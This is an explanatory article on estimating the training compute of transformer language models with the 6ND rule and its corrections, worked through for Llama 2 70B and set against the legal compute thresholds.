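# How the training compute of transformers grows with parameters and data, and which model sizes the legal thresholds cover

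## What do parameters, tokens and FLOP measure?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic needed to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most of today's large language models, it depends mainly on how many adjustable numbers the model contains (its parameters) and how much text it processes during training (counted in tokens). The training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

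Several laws attach duties to AI models based on their training compute, with thresholds at 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A model's advertised parameter count is therefore not enough to determine which duties apply to it.

### Tokens and the transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces that range from a single character to a whole word. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into these pieces and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows the string "tiktoken is great!" split into six tokens, with the spaces included: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Common words usually have their own token, while rare ones are split into several. In *The difference between tokens and words*, the mathematician John D. Cook gives the example of "trumpet", which is one token, and "flugelhorn", which is four.

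As a rule of thumb, a token of English text is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* The ratio was similar in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which used 96 gigabytes of web text. Its 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words and a little over four bytes per token. The ratio varies with the language and the tokeniser, so two developers can report different token counts for the same text. By OpenAI's ratio, 2 trillion tokens are about 1.5 trillion English words, or fifteen million books of 100,000 words each.

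A transformer predicts the next token in a sequence. It first looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and adds a weighted mixture of information from the earlier tokens' vectors to the current token's vector. In "The violinist tuned her", the vector for "her" can thus carry information about "violinist". The second part, the feed-forward block, transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, which had 50,257 entries in the models of Kaplan and colleagues. To write text, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

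### Parameters

Parameters are the numbers that govern these calculations and that training adjusts. Most are weights, each of which sets the strength of one connection between two nodes of the network. If a layer connects each of 1,024 inputs to each of 4,096 outputs, it has 1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 weights. Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models. Its method notes, *Estimation*, use this kind of calculation, layer by layer, to work out a model's size when the developer has not published it. N stands for the number of parameters in the whole model.

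For a standard transformer there is a shortcut. Kaplan and colleagues approximate N as 12 × the number of layers × the square of the vector length. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, so

N ≈ 12 × 48 × 1,600² ≈ 1.47 billion.

They leave out the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors (the "embedding"). Here the table holds 50,257 × 1,600 ≈ 80 million parameters, which would add about 5% to the count. Whether to include it is a matter of convention, and the choice matters less as models grow, because the table grows in proportion to the vector length while the layers grow with the square of that length.

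Training changes the values of a model's parameters but leaves their number, N, the same. A model with a billion parameters has all of them before the first training step, when their values are essentially random. N therefore determines how much memory the model occupies, but it doesn't show whether a developer trained the model for an afternoon or for three months.

### Pre-training and post-training

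Developers train a language model in stages. The first stage, pre-training, usually takes the most computation. At each step, the computer runs a batch of text through the model and compares the model's predicted probabilities at each position with the token that comes next. A passage of a thousand tokens yields about a thousand such comparisons. The computer then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable.

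In the standard set-up of Kaplan and colleagues, one step used 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, and a run had 250,000 steps. Multiplied out, that is 131 billion tokens. But their training text held only about 22 billion tokens once they had set some aside for testing, so such a run went through the same text nearly six times. For counting work, the figure that matters is 131 billion, since the computer repeats the arithmetic on each pass. The letter D stands here for the number of tokens processed, repeats included. (Kaplan and colleagues use D for the size of the dataset. The two agree when a run goes through its data exactly once.)

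According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pre-training a general-purpose model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model", which has a broad grasp of text but is not yet fit for a particular use. Further training, called post-training, then refines it. Developers may continue training on selected examples, such as good answers to questions, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the better-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

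Bengio and colleagues class post-training as moderately compute-intensive, but report that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Post-training adds its own tokens and FLOP to those of pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model must also generate answers before they can be scored, a step that pre-training lacks. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the computation for generating those tokens separately from the computation for training on them. Answering users' questions after training is inference, which also uses FLOP but does not count as training compute.

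### FLOP and FLOP/s

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with a string of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of such numbers.

Sources can count FLOP differently, which can mislead a reader who compares them. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. Chips often do both in a single instruction, but Epoch AI counts them as two FLOP, as manufacturers usually do when they report chip performance. Counting the pair as one FLOP would halve the total for the same training run. Epoch AI also doesn't adjust for precision. It counts a 16-bit multiplication and a 32-bit multiplication as one operation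 each, although the 16-bit one is less exact and usually faster.

FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures the speed of hardware. The relation is that of kilometres to kilometres per hour. Epoch AI's estimate for ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI trained in 2020, shows how one becomes the other. OpenAI had disclosed that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 "V100-days", meaning 2,500 days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip or the same total spread over many chips. A V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for memory and for one another, so Epoch AI assumed that the run achieved 30% of it, a share known as utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds. Hence

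2,500 × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 × 86,400 s ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

If OpenAI had used ten times as many chips for a tenth of the time, at the same utilisation, the cluster would have been ten times as fast, but the total training compute would have been the same.

Many engineers write "FLOPs", with a small s, for a number of operations and "FLOPS", with a capital S, for operations per second, but plenty of authors mix them up. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, in its calculation for the image-recognition network AlexNet, uses "PF" first for the speed of a graphics card and then for the total work done. The speed of a chip or data centre is measured in FLOP/s and the total work of a training run in FLOP, so the safest test is whether a figure describes a machine or a finished job. The word "compute" is also ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues note that it can mean processing speed,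 the hardware itself or computational resources in general. "Training compute", written C, always means a total number of operations.

Older papers often report that total in petaflop-days, also written PF-days or petaflop/s-days. "Peta" stands for 10^15. One petaflop-day is the work of a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a full day:

10^15 × 24 × 3,600 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

A petaflop-day is an amount of computation, not of time, just as a kilowatt-hour is an amount of energy. OpenAI's 2018 analysis puts the training compute of the original 2017 transformer at 0.089 petaflop-days, or 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI counted operations from the model's design and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP, which is close agreement for estimates made from the outside.

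### Powers of ten

The exponent in 10^25 is the number of zeros after the 1, so raising it by one multiplies the number by ten. A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes as much compute as ten runs of 10^25 FLOP.

The last column below shows how long a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, would need if it ran at its rated speed without pause, which no real training run manages. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists that speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic.

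| Training compute | In petaflop-days | One H100 at its full rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | about 1,160 | 1.6 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 116,000 | 160 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 1.16 million | 1,600 years |

Training the original transformer took around 7 × 10^18 FLOP, far below all of these. About 1.4 million training runs of that size would add up to 10^25 FLOP.

Exponents also make large numbers easy to multiply, because multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents. A billion is 10^9 and a trillion is 10^12, so a billion times a trillion is 10^21.

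An estimate of training compute can be useful even if it is off by a good deal. Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" when it puts a 90% probability on the true value being within a factor of three either way. If a model has a "Confident" estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the true value is probably between about 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26. It is very likely above 10^25, but it could be above or below 10^26.

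### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters outside the lookup table, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of them. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that a mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with several blocks side by side. These blocks are called "experts", though nobody assigns them subjects. A small routing component selects a few experts for each token, typically two according to the textbook.

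Take a toy model with eight experts, of which each token uses two. Suppose that the attention parts and everything else that all tokens share come to 2 billion parameters, and that each expert, added up over all the layers, has 1 billion. Then

total parameters = 2 + 8 × 1 = 10 billion,

active parameters = 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 billion.

Active parameters are those that a single token passes through. Here they make up 40% of the total, because each token uses the shared part as well as two of the eight experts. The router chooses experts separately for each token in each layer, so a long training run uses all eight and adjusts all 10 billion parameters. The hardware must also hold all 10 billion in memory, but the arithmetic for each token is roughly that of a dense model with 4 billion.

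If the developer doubles the number of experts to sixteen and still uses two per token, the total rises to 18 billion parameters but the active count stays at 4 billion, so training on the same text takes about as much computation as before. A dense model with 10 billion parameters has the same total as the first toy model but needs about two and a half times as much computation per token. Epoch AI therefore counts only the active experts when it estimates the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model, and N in the rule of six times parameters times tokens is the number of active parameters.

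## Why is training compute about six times parameters times tokens?

Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer is matrix multiplication, and nearly every parameter is an entry in one of the matrices. During training, each token uses each entry three times: once when the model makes its prediction and twice when the computer works out how to adjust the parameters. Each use takes one multiplication and one addition. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token, and for N parameters and D tokens

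C ≈ 6 × N × D.

### The forward pass

The forward pass runs text through the model to produce predictions. Consider a layer small enough to work out by hand, with three inputs, two outputs and six weights. A token arrives as the vector (1, 2, 3). The weights for the first output are (2, 1, 4) and those for the second are (3, 5, 2). The layer multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products:

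first output = 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 16,

second output = 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 19.

Each weight takes part in one multiplication, and the chip adds the product to a running sum that starts at zero. That is six multiplications and six additions, or 12 FLOP, which is two per weight. (By hand one would need only four additions, because the first product in each row has nothing to be added to. In a layer with thousands of inputs this changes the count by less than a tenth of a per cent.)

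The next token's vector is multiplied by the same weights, which takes another 12 FLOP. The forward pass of a whole model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token. Running the model after training, called inference, uses only this pass, so it takes about a third as much compute per token as training.

### The backward pass

The loss is a number computed from the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The lower that probability, the higher the loss. To reduce the loss, the computer first calculates a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. It calculates the gradients one layer at a time, starting from the last.

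Suppose the backward pass has reached the small layer above and already has the gradients 0.2 and −0.1 for its two outputs. Raising the first output slightly would raise the loss by 0.2 times that amount, and raising the second slightly would lower the loss by 0.1 times that amount. The backward pass still has two calculations to do for this layer.

One gives the gradients for the weights. Each is the gradient of the output that the weight feeds, times the input that the weight multiplied:

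first row: 0.2 × (1, 2, 3) = (0.2, 0.4, 0.6),

second row: −0.1 × (1, 2, 3) = (−0.1, −0.2, −0.3).

This takes six multiplications. It also takes six additions, because the computer adds up the gradients from the many tokens in a batch. The total is 12 FLOP.

The other calculation gives the gradients for the inputs. The layer before produced those inputs, and the computer cannot continue into that layer without knowing how they affect the loss:

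first input: 2 × 0.2 + 3 × (−0.1) = 0.1,

second input: 1 × 0.2 + 5 × (−0.1) = −0.3,

third input: 4 × 0.2 + 2 × (−0.1) = 0.6.

All six weights appear once more, each in one multiplication and one addition, for another 12 FLOP. The backward pass thus costs 24 FLOP and the whole training calculation 36, or six for each of the six weights. For a model with N parameters:

| Calculation | FLOP per token | In the small layer |
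|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2N | 12 |
| Gradients for the weights | 2N | 12 |
| Gradients for the inputs | 2N | 12 |
| Total | 6N | 36 |

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* derives the two-to-one ratio between backward and forward passes in the same way. With large batches, it gives a ratio of only one to one for the first layer, which has no earlier layer to pass gradients to, but this hardly affects the overall ratio in a model with dozens of layers. With small batches, the ratio can rise to three to one in the other layers, because the compute for updating the weights is no longer negligible.

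Updating the weights adds negligible compute because the computer does it once per batch, not once per token, and language models train on large batches. In the standard set-up of Kaplan and colleagues, a batch held about 524,000 tokens. Even if the update took 100 operations per weight, it would add only 0.0002 to the six operations per weight per token.

### How the total scales

Because the rule is a product, a change in N or D carries over to C in proportion. Take a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens:

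6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

| Change | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1 |
| Double N | 2 billion | 20 billion | 2.4 × 10^20 | 2 |
| Double D | 1 billion | 40 billion | 2.4 × 10^20 | 2 |
| Double both | 2 billion | 40 billion | 4.8 × 10^20 | 4 |
| Ten times both | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 100 |

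A developer who makes each new model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much text therefore uses 100 times as much compute with each generation. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 billion tokens also takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, the same as the model in the first row, but it may not perform as well. Only experiments can show which split between parameters and tokens is best.

### Attention and long contexts

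Some of the arithmetic in a transformer involves no parameters. In attention, the model multiplies token vectors by one another, so the work depends on the context length T, the number of tokens it processes together. L is the number of layers, and d is the width, the length of each token's vector.

In each layer, the model first compares a token with the T tokens in the context. Each comparison multiplies two vectors of d numbers and adds up the products, so the comparisons cost 2Td in total. The model then adds up T vectors, weighted by the results, which costs 2Td again. The forward pass therefore takes 4Td. The backward pass takes twice that, for a sum of 12Td per layer, and over all layers

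attention ≈ 12 × L × T × d FLOP per token.

A language model may use only earlier tokens to predict the next one. Simple software computes all T comparisons for each token and then blanks out ("masks") those with later tokens, while better software skips them. On average, a token has half the context before it, so skipping reduces the term to 6 × L × T × d. *CWM* (2025), the paper on an open model for code research, adds the term to 6N in this form.

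How much this matters depends on the shape of the model. In the standard shape of Kaplan and colleagues, N = 12 × L × d², so 6N = 72 × L × d². Dividing the attention term by this gives

12LTd / 72Ld² = T / 6d,

or T / 12d if the software skips masked positions. The number of layers cancels out. For a width of 8,192, typical of a large model:

| Context length | Added to 6N, all positions | Added to 6N, masked positions skipped |
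|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4% | 2% |
| 8,192 | 17% | 8% |
| 32,768 | 67% | 33% |
| 131,072 | 267% | 133% |

The correction reaches 10% when the context is about 0.6 times the width (roughly 4,900 tokens here), or about 1.2 times with skipping (roughly 9,800 tokens). It equals the rest of the arithmetic at six times the width (roughly 49,000 tokens), or twelve times with skipping (roughly 98,000 tokens).

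*How To Scale Your Model* puts the point of equality at a sequence length of eight times the width, because it assumes a newer feed-forward block with three weight matrices instead of two. Each layer then has 16d² parameters, so attention takes a smaller share of the compute. For Gemma-27B, which has a width of 4,608, the point of equality is about 37,000 tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues left the attention term out of their estimates because they considered it relatively small when the model width d is greater than T/12, where T is the context length. But in their own formula, the term is as large as everything else combined at d = T/12, and it becomes small only when d is many times T/12. It was small for most of their models, because their contexts were mostly 1,024 tokens, for which T/12 is 85, and most of the models were far wider than that.

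Kaplan and colleagues' formula also gives 2LTd for attention in the forward pass, where the derivation above gives 4LTd. They count the query-key products but leave out the weighted sum, as the comparison of published counts in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows. Their total happens to be correct for software that skips masked positions.

Few developers train at the maximum context length throughout, so a model's advertised context window is a poor guide to the size of the correction, which has to be averaged over the tokens trained at each length. Suppose a model of width 8,192 sees 95% of its tokens in contexts of 4,096 and the last 5% in contexts of 131,072, with masked positions skipped. Attention adds 0.95 × 4.2% ≈ 4% from the short contexts and 0.05 × 133% ≈ 7% from the long ones. Total training compute is therefore about 11% more than 6ND, even though attention more than doubles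 the compute per token in the long contexts.

Newer designs also reduce the term itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that accept a million tokens. Some of their layers merge the stored entries of neighbouring tokens and let each token attend to only a selected few of the merged entries. Other layers attend to everything, but only after much heavier merging. In the smaller model, V4-Flash, 21 layers select at most 512 entries and 20 layers read a store compressed 128 to 1, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). With a million tokens of context, the compressed store has about 7,800 entries, so a token reads

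(21 × 512 + 20 × 7,800) / 41 ≈ 4,000

entries per layer on average, where ordinary attention would read up to a million. (This leaves aside a small window of recent tokens that the selecting layers also read.) Selection has its own cost, since a component called an indexer has to scan the candidates first, and that scan still grows with the context.

DeepSeek estimates that the larger model, V4-Pro, needs only 27% as many FLOP per token as its predecessor V3.2 at a million tokens of context, although it has more active parameters. This figure is for inference at an extreme context length, so it doesn't show that training compute fell by 73%, but it does show that the formula 12LTd can greatly overstate attention compute in such models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor in which no layer uses ordinary full attention. Two of its forty layers attend only to a sliding window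 of nearby tokens, and the other 38 use a new version of the compressed, selective attention.

Linear attention replaces the comparisons between tokens with a running summary of fixed size. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) counts 2Td FLOP per token and layer in the forward pass for ordinary attention with masked positions skipped, and 5d at any context length for the two alternatives that need the least compute. A model built entirely from such layers would fit 6ND at any context length, while a hybrid model needs the correction only for its ordinary attention layers.

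### Embeddings, repeated data and shared parameters

The lookup table that turns tokens into vectors contains parameters, but using it involves almost no arithmetic. The computer just fetches one row for each token, so Epoch AI counts zero FLOP for this step. At the other end of the model, turning the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary requires a matrix multiplication, which takes six FLOP per matrix entry in training, like any other.

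Some models use the same matrix to look up input tokens and to compute the output, so Kaplan and colleagues' table of operations lists compute for the output step but no additional parameters. In the largest GPT-2, this matrix is about 5% of the size of the rest of the model, so including the output step raises the compute estimate by about 5%.

There are thus three defensible values of N. One leaves out both vocabulary matrices, one includes only the output matrix, and one includes both. Including only the output matrix matches the arithmetic best. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports all three values for small models in which the vocabulary matrices make up between 15% and 67% of all parameters. At 67%, N is about three times as large with both matrices included as with both left out.

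The choice matters much less for large models. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula to the model sizes in an earlier DeepMind study, all with a vocabulary of 32,000:

total parameters ≈ M + 47,491 × M^(1/3),

where M excludes embeddings. At 10 million, the embeddings are about half of the total. At 1 billion they add 47 million, or 5%, and at 70 billion they would add about 0.3% if the fit still holds at that size. Pearce and Song trace much of a well-known disagreement over how to divide compute between N and D to this difference in counting at small scale.

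Repeated data needs no correction, because D already counts every pass. If a paper reports only the size of the dataset, the reader has to multiply. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) writes the rule as

C ≈ 6 × N × U × (1 + R),

where U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repetitions after the first pass. A trillion unique tokens seen four times give R = 3 and D = 4 trillion. Developers often repeat some sources more than others. For the 1.4-trillion-token run of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, list 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, 1.24 over a large web collection and 0.77 over another, C4. All of these passes are already in the 1.4 trillion.

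The rule also assumes that a network uses each parameter once per token, which is not true of networks that share parameters. An image-recognition network may apply one small filter at thousands of positions in a picture, so a filter of 75 numbers can account for millions of operations. For these networks, Epoch AI counts connections instead of parameters, at two FLOP per connection in the forward pass. Counting connections also works for a transformer that sends each token through the same layers several times. If such a model has 1 billion parameters and uses each one four times per token, N in the rule should be 4 billion.

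### Why mixture-of-experts models need the active count

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through only some of the experts. The others do no multiplications for that token in the forward pass. Because they did not affect the prediction, they receive no gradient from that token in the backward pass. Training therefore takes about six FLOP per token for each parameter the token passes through, and none for the rest. Using experts also requires chips to exchange more data, which takes time but adds no FLOP.

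The error from using the total count is simply the ratio of total to active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 49 billion, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. With the active count,

6 × 49 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

With the total count,

6 × 1.6 × 10^12 × 33 × 10^12 ≈ 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The second figure is 33 times too high. Using it would raise the estimate of the model's pre-training compute from just below 10^25 FLOP to well above 10^26. For V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters out of 284 billion, the estimate would be 22 times too high.

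Compute estimates that count only active parameters also agree with what developers report about their hardware use. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied formulas for dense models to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, counting only the roughly 38 billion used for each token. The result was 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which the paper converts into about 2.5 million hours of chip time. DeepSeek had reported 2.8 million. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 44 million hours. The conversion depends on an assumed chip speed and utilisation, but no plausible change in those could explain a 16-fold difference from DeepSeek's figure.

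In a mixture-of-experts model, the attention term does not shrink when fewer experts are active. Its share of 6N is calculated with N as the number of active parameters, so a long context adds a larger share of compute than the model's total size would suggest.

### How close the rule comes to a full count

Hoffmann and colleagues checked the rule against an itemised count. Their appendix lists the forward operations one by one: the embedding, the attention matrices, the comparisons between tokens, the conversion of the results into weights, the weighted sums, the feed-forward block and the final scores. They then assume, like Kaplan and colleagues, that the backward pass costs twice as much. For six model sizes they report the ratio of this count to 6ND:

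| Parameters | Itemised count ÷ 6ND |
|---|---|
| 73 million | 1.03 |
| 305 million | 1.10 |
| 552 million | 1.08 |
| 1.1 billion | 1.04 |
| 1.6 billion | 1.03 |
| 6.8 billion | 0.99 |

They conclude that the differences are very small and do not affect their analysis.

For the smallest models, the itemised count and 6ND agree partly by coincidence. The published ratios of the itemised count to 6ND can be reproduced from the dimensions in the same appendix, with a context of 2,048 tokens, but only if the itemised count leaves out the embedding and the final scores. The N in 6ND, however, includes the vocabulary matrices. In the 73-million-parameter model, attention makes the itemised count larger, the vocabulary parameters make 6ND larger, and the two effects nearly cancel. Adding the final scores, which the model does have to compute, raises that model's ratio from 1.03 to about 1.3. For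 the 6.8-billion-parameter model, the ratio rises only from 0.99 to 1.01, so the conclusion still holds for large models with short contexts, where it matters most.

Unusual shapes can do more damage. *Don't be lazy* (2025), a study of very deep and narrow transformers, includes one with 63 layers, a width of only 256 and 49.8 million parameters outside the embeddings. A detailed count of its training on 1.5 billion tokens gives 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP. The rule gives

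6 × 49.8 × 10^6 × 1.5 × 10^9 ≈ 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP,

which is too low by a factor of 2.8. Most of the gap is attention. The batch size and number of steps imply passages of about 2,000 tokens, eight times the width, so the attention term comes to about 390 million FLOP per token, against 300 million for 6N.

Comparing designs is another reason to count operations in detail. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) compares 20 changes to the transformer and counts each operation, because 6N lumps together the compute used by attention and the feed-forward block. A modification that doubled the compute used by attention without adding parameters would leave 6N unchanged.

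The chips may also do work that these counts leave out. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard some and recompute them when needed. According to EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains open language models, this adds at most one more forward pass. The compute per token can then rise by up to a third, from 6N to 8N.

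Estimates for many models at once usually ignore these details. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training AI models, gives a typical range of 5 to 8 for the multiplier and uses 6 as its baseline. If that range is right, the true total is between 17% below 6ND and 33% above it. Entering the wrong parameter count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro causes a much larger error, a factor of 33.

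## How much compute does a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens need?

With N = 70 billion and D = 2 trillion, the rule gives

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

This is 8.4 times the lowest legal threshold, 10^23 FLOP. The training compute would have to be about 12 times as large to reach 10^25 and 119 times as large to reach 10^26.

These figures match Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Newer models have surpassed it, but *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) discloses its size, token count and chip time, so readers can check the calculation. Meta trained it in batches of 4 million tokens, which works out to about 500,000 steps of 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP each. Four such steps take roughly as much compute as the entire training of the original 2017 transformer. The 2 trillion tokens cover only pre-training, not the additional training that turned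 the base model into a chatbot.

### Checking the result against chip time

The hardware method, which also gave the estimate for ImageGPT, starts from the machines instead of the model:

C = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation.

Touvron and colleagues report 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips for the 70B model, which is what 2,048 chips would use in exactly 35 days. The A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, according to Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, a paper from Nvidia. This is the speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training. At full speed the chips could have done

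1,720,320 × 3,600 s × 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 1.93 × 10^24 FLOP.

That figure is an upper limit, because no chip runs faster than its peak speed. It is about a fifth of 10^25, so the chip time alone shows that the pre-training of Llama 2 70B stayed below that threshold.

Dividing the 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP from the rule by the ceiling gives a utilisation of 43%, or about 136 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is plausible. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Korthikanti and colleagues measured 41.5% for a model with 22 billion parameters and 51.4% for one with 175 billion, both on A100s. EleutherAI reaches 150 to 180 trillion FLOP/s per A100 with its own software, and its engineers suspect a fault if the speed drops below 115 trillion.

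The 43% was calculated from the rule's own estimate of 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so it does not independently confirm that estimate. The chip time and the usual utilisation of 20% to 60% show only that the total lay between 3.9 × 10^23 and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. But the check would catch a gross error. If Meta had trained the model on 6 trillion tokens, for example, the chips would have needed an impossible utilisation of 130%.

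The rest of the Llama 2 family provides a better test. Meta trained all four sizes on 2 trillion tokens, so chip time should grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

| Model | 6ND | A100 chip-hours | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 184,320 | 41% |
| 13B | 1.56 × 10^23 | 368,640 | 38% |
| 34B | 4.08 × 10^23 | 1,038,336 | 35% |
| 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1,720,320 | 43% |

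The largest model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest and took 9.3 times as much chip time to train. The 34B model had the lowest utilisation, perhaps partly because its chips ran under a power cap of 350 watts instead of 400.

The parameter method works before training starts, but only for someone who knows N and D, which developers often keep secret. The hardware method requires no knowledge of the model's design, but it requires the chip's peak speed for the number format used in training. On an H100, the 8-bit peak is about twice the 16-bit peak, so confusing the two formats roughly doubles or halves the estimate. In an earlier comparison that Erben and colleagues cite, the two methods typically agreed and differed by at most a factor of two, even where the researchers had to guess some inputs.

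### Attention and the exact parameter count

The attention term, 12 × L × T × d FLOP per token, comes on top of the rule. Llama 2 has a context length T of 4,096. For the number of layers L and the width d, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 80 and 8,192 in the later Llama 3 70B, whose design, according to Meta, does not deviate significantly from that of Llama 2. With these dimensions, attention adds

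12 × 80 × 4,096 × 8,192 ≈ 3.2 × 10^10 FLOP per token,

while 6N is 4.2 × 10^11. The correction is therefore about 8%, or 4% if the software skips masked positions, and the total rises to 9.0 × 10^23 or 8.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

"70 billion" is itself a rounded number. In each layer, attention has two weight matrices of 8,192 × 8,192 and two smaller ones of 8,192 × 1,024, and the feed-forward block has three of 8,192 × 28,672:

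2 × 8,192² + 2 × 8,192 × 1,024 + 3 × 8,192 × 28,672 ≈ 856 million.

The 80 layers contain 68.5 billion parameters. The output matrix for Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens adds 0.26 billion, so about 68.7 billion parameters take part in the multiplications. With this N, the rule gives 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and adding attention with masked positions skipped brings the total to about 8.6 × 10^23. The simple answer is about 2% lower than this because it rounds N up to 70 billion and omits attention, and these two errors partly cancel.

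### When chips do the same work twice

The chips may have done more arithmetic than any of these totals, since recomputing activations (the intermediate results of the forward pass) can raise the work from 6ND to 8ND operations. With full recomputation, the software keeps only the inputs to each layer, or to each group of layers. For a model of this size and dataset, the total is then

8 × 70 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.12 × 10^24 FLOP,

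still only a ninth of 10^25.

Korthikanti and colleagues timed recomputation on one layer of their 22B model. A forward and backward pass took 19.6 milliseconds with all activations stored and 27.2 with full recomputation. That is 39% longer, more than the 33% expected from the number of operations. They also tested a selective version that recomputes only the comparisons between tokens and the steps that follow directly from them, which produce a lot of data with little arithmetic. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, discarding the results of these steps saves 70% of the memory for activations. In the 22B test, selective recomputation cut the extra time from 39% to 7%.

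The paper estimates the additional arithmetic for GPT-3 at 2.7%. However, its formula counts the repeated forward operations three times, as if the chips also repeated the backward pass. The paper's own list of operations gives only about 0.9%. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 70B, the same count gives 2.6%, because the context is longer and the vectors are shorter than in GPT-3.

Recomputation also means that utilisation can be measured in two ways. Model FLOPs utilisation counts only the operations that the model needs, while hardware FLOPs utilisation also counts the repeated ones. If Meta used full recomputation for Llama 2 70B, the model utilisation was still 43% but the hardware utilisation was 58%. That would be high but achievable. Nvidia's researchers report a model utilisation of 42.1% with full recomputation for a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s, or about 56%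 hardware utilisation. With selective recomputation and a second memory-saving technique, the model utilisation on the same chips rose to 54.2%.

The result of the hardware method depends on which of the two utilisation figures a developer has published. Multiplying by model utilisation gives an estimate of the arithmetic the model needs, which is comparable with 6ND. Using hardware utilisation instead gives the arithmetic the chips performed, which can be a third higher.

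### The same size with more data

Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so dividing a compute total by that number gives the number of tokens needed to reach it.

| Tokens | Training compute (6ND) | Example or threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 trillion | 10^23 FLOP | lowest threshold |
| 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | Llama 2 70B |
| 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Llama 3 70B |
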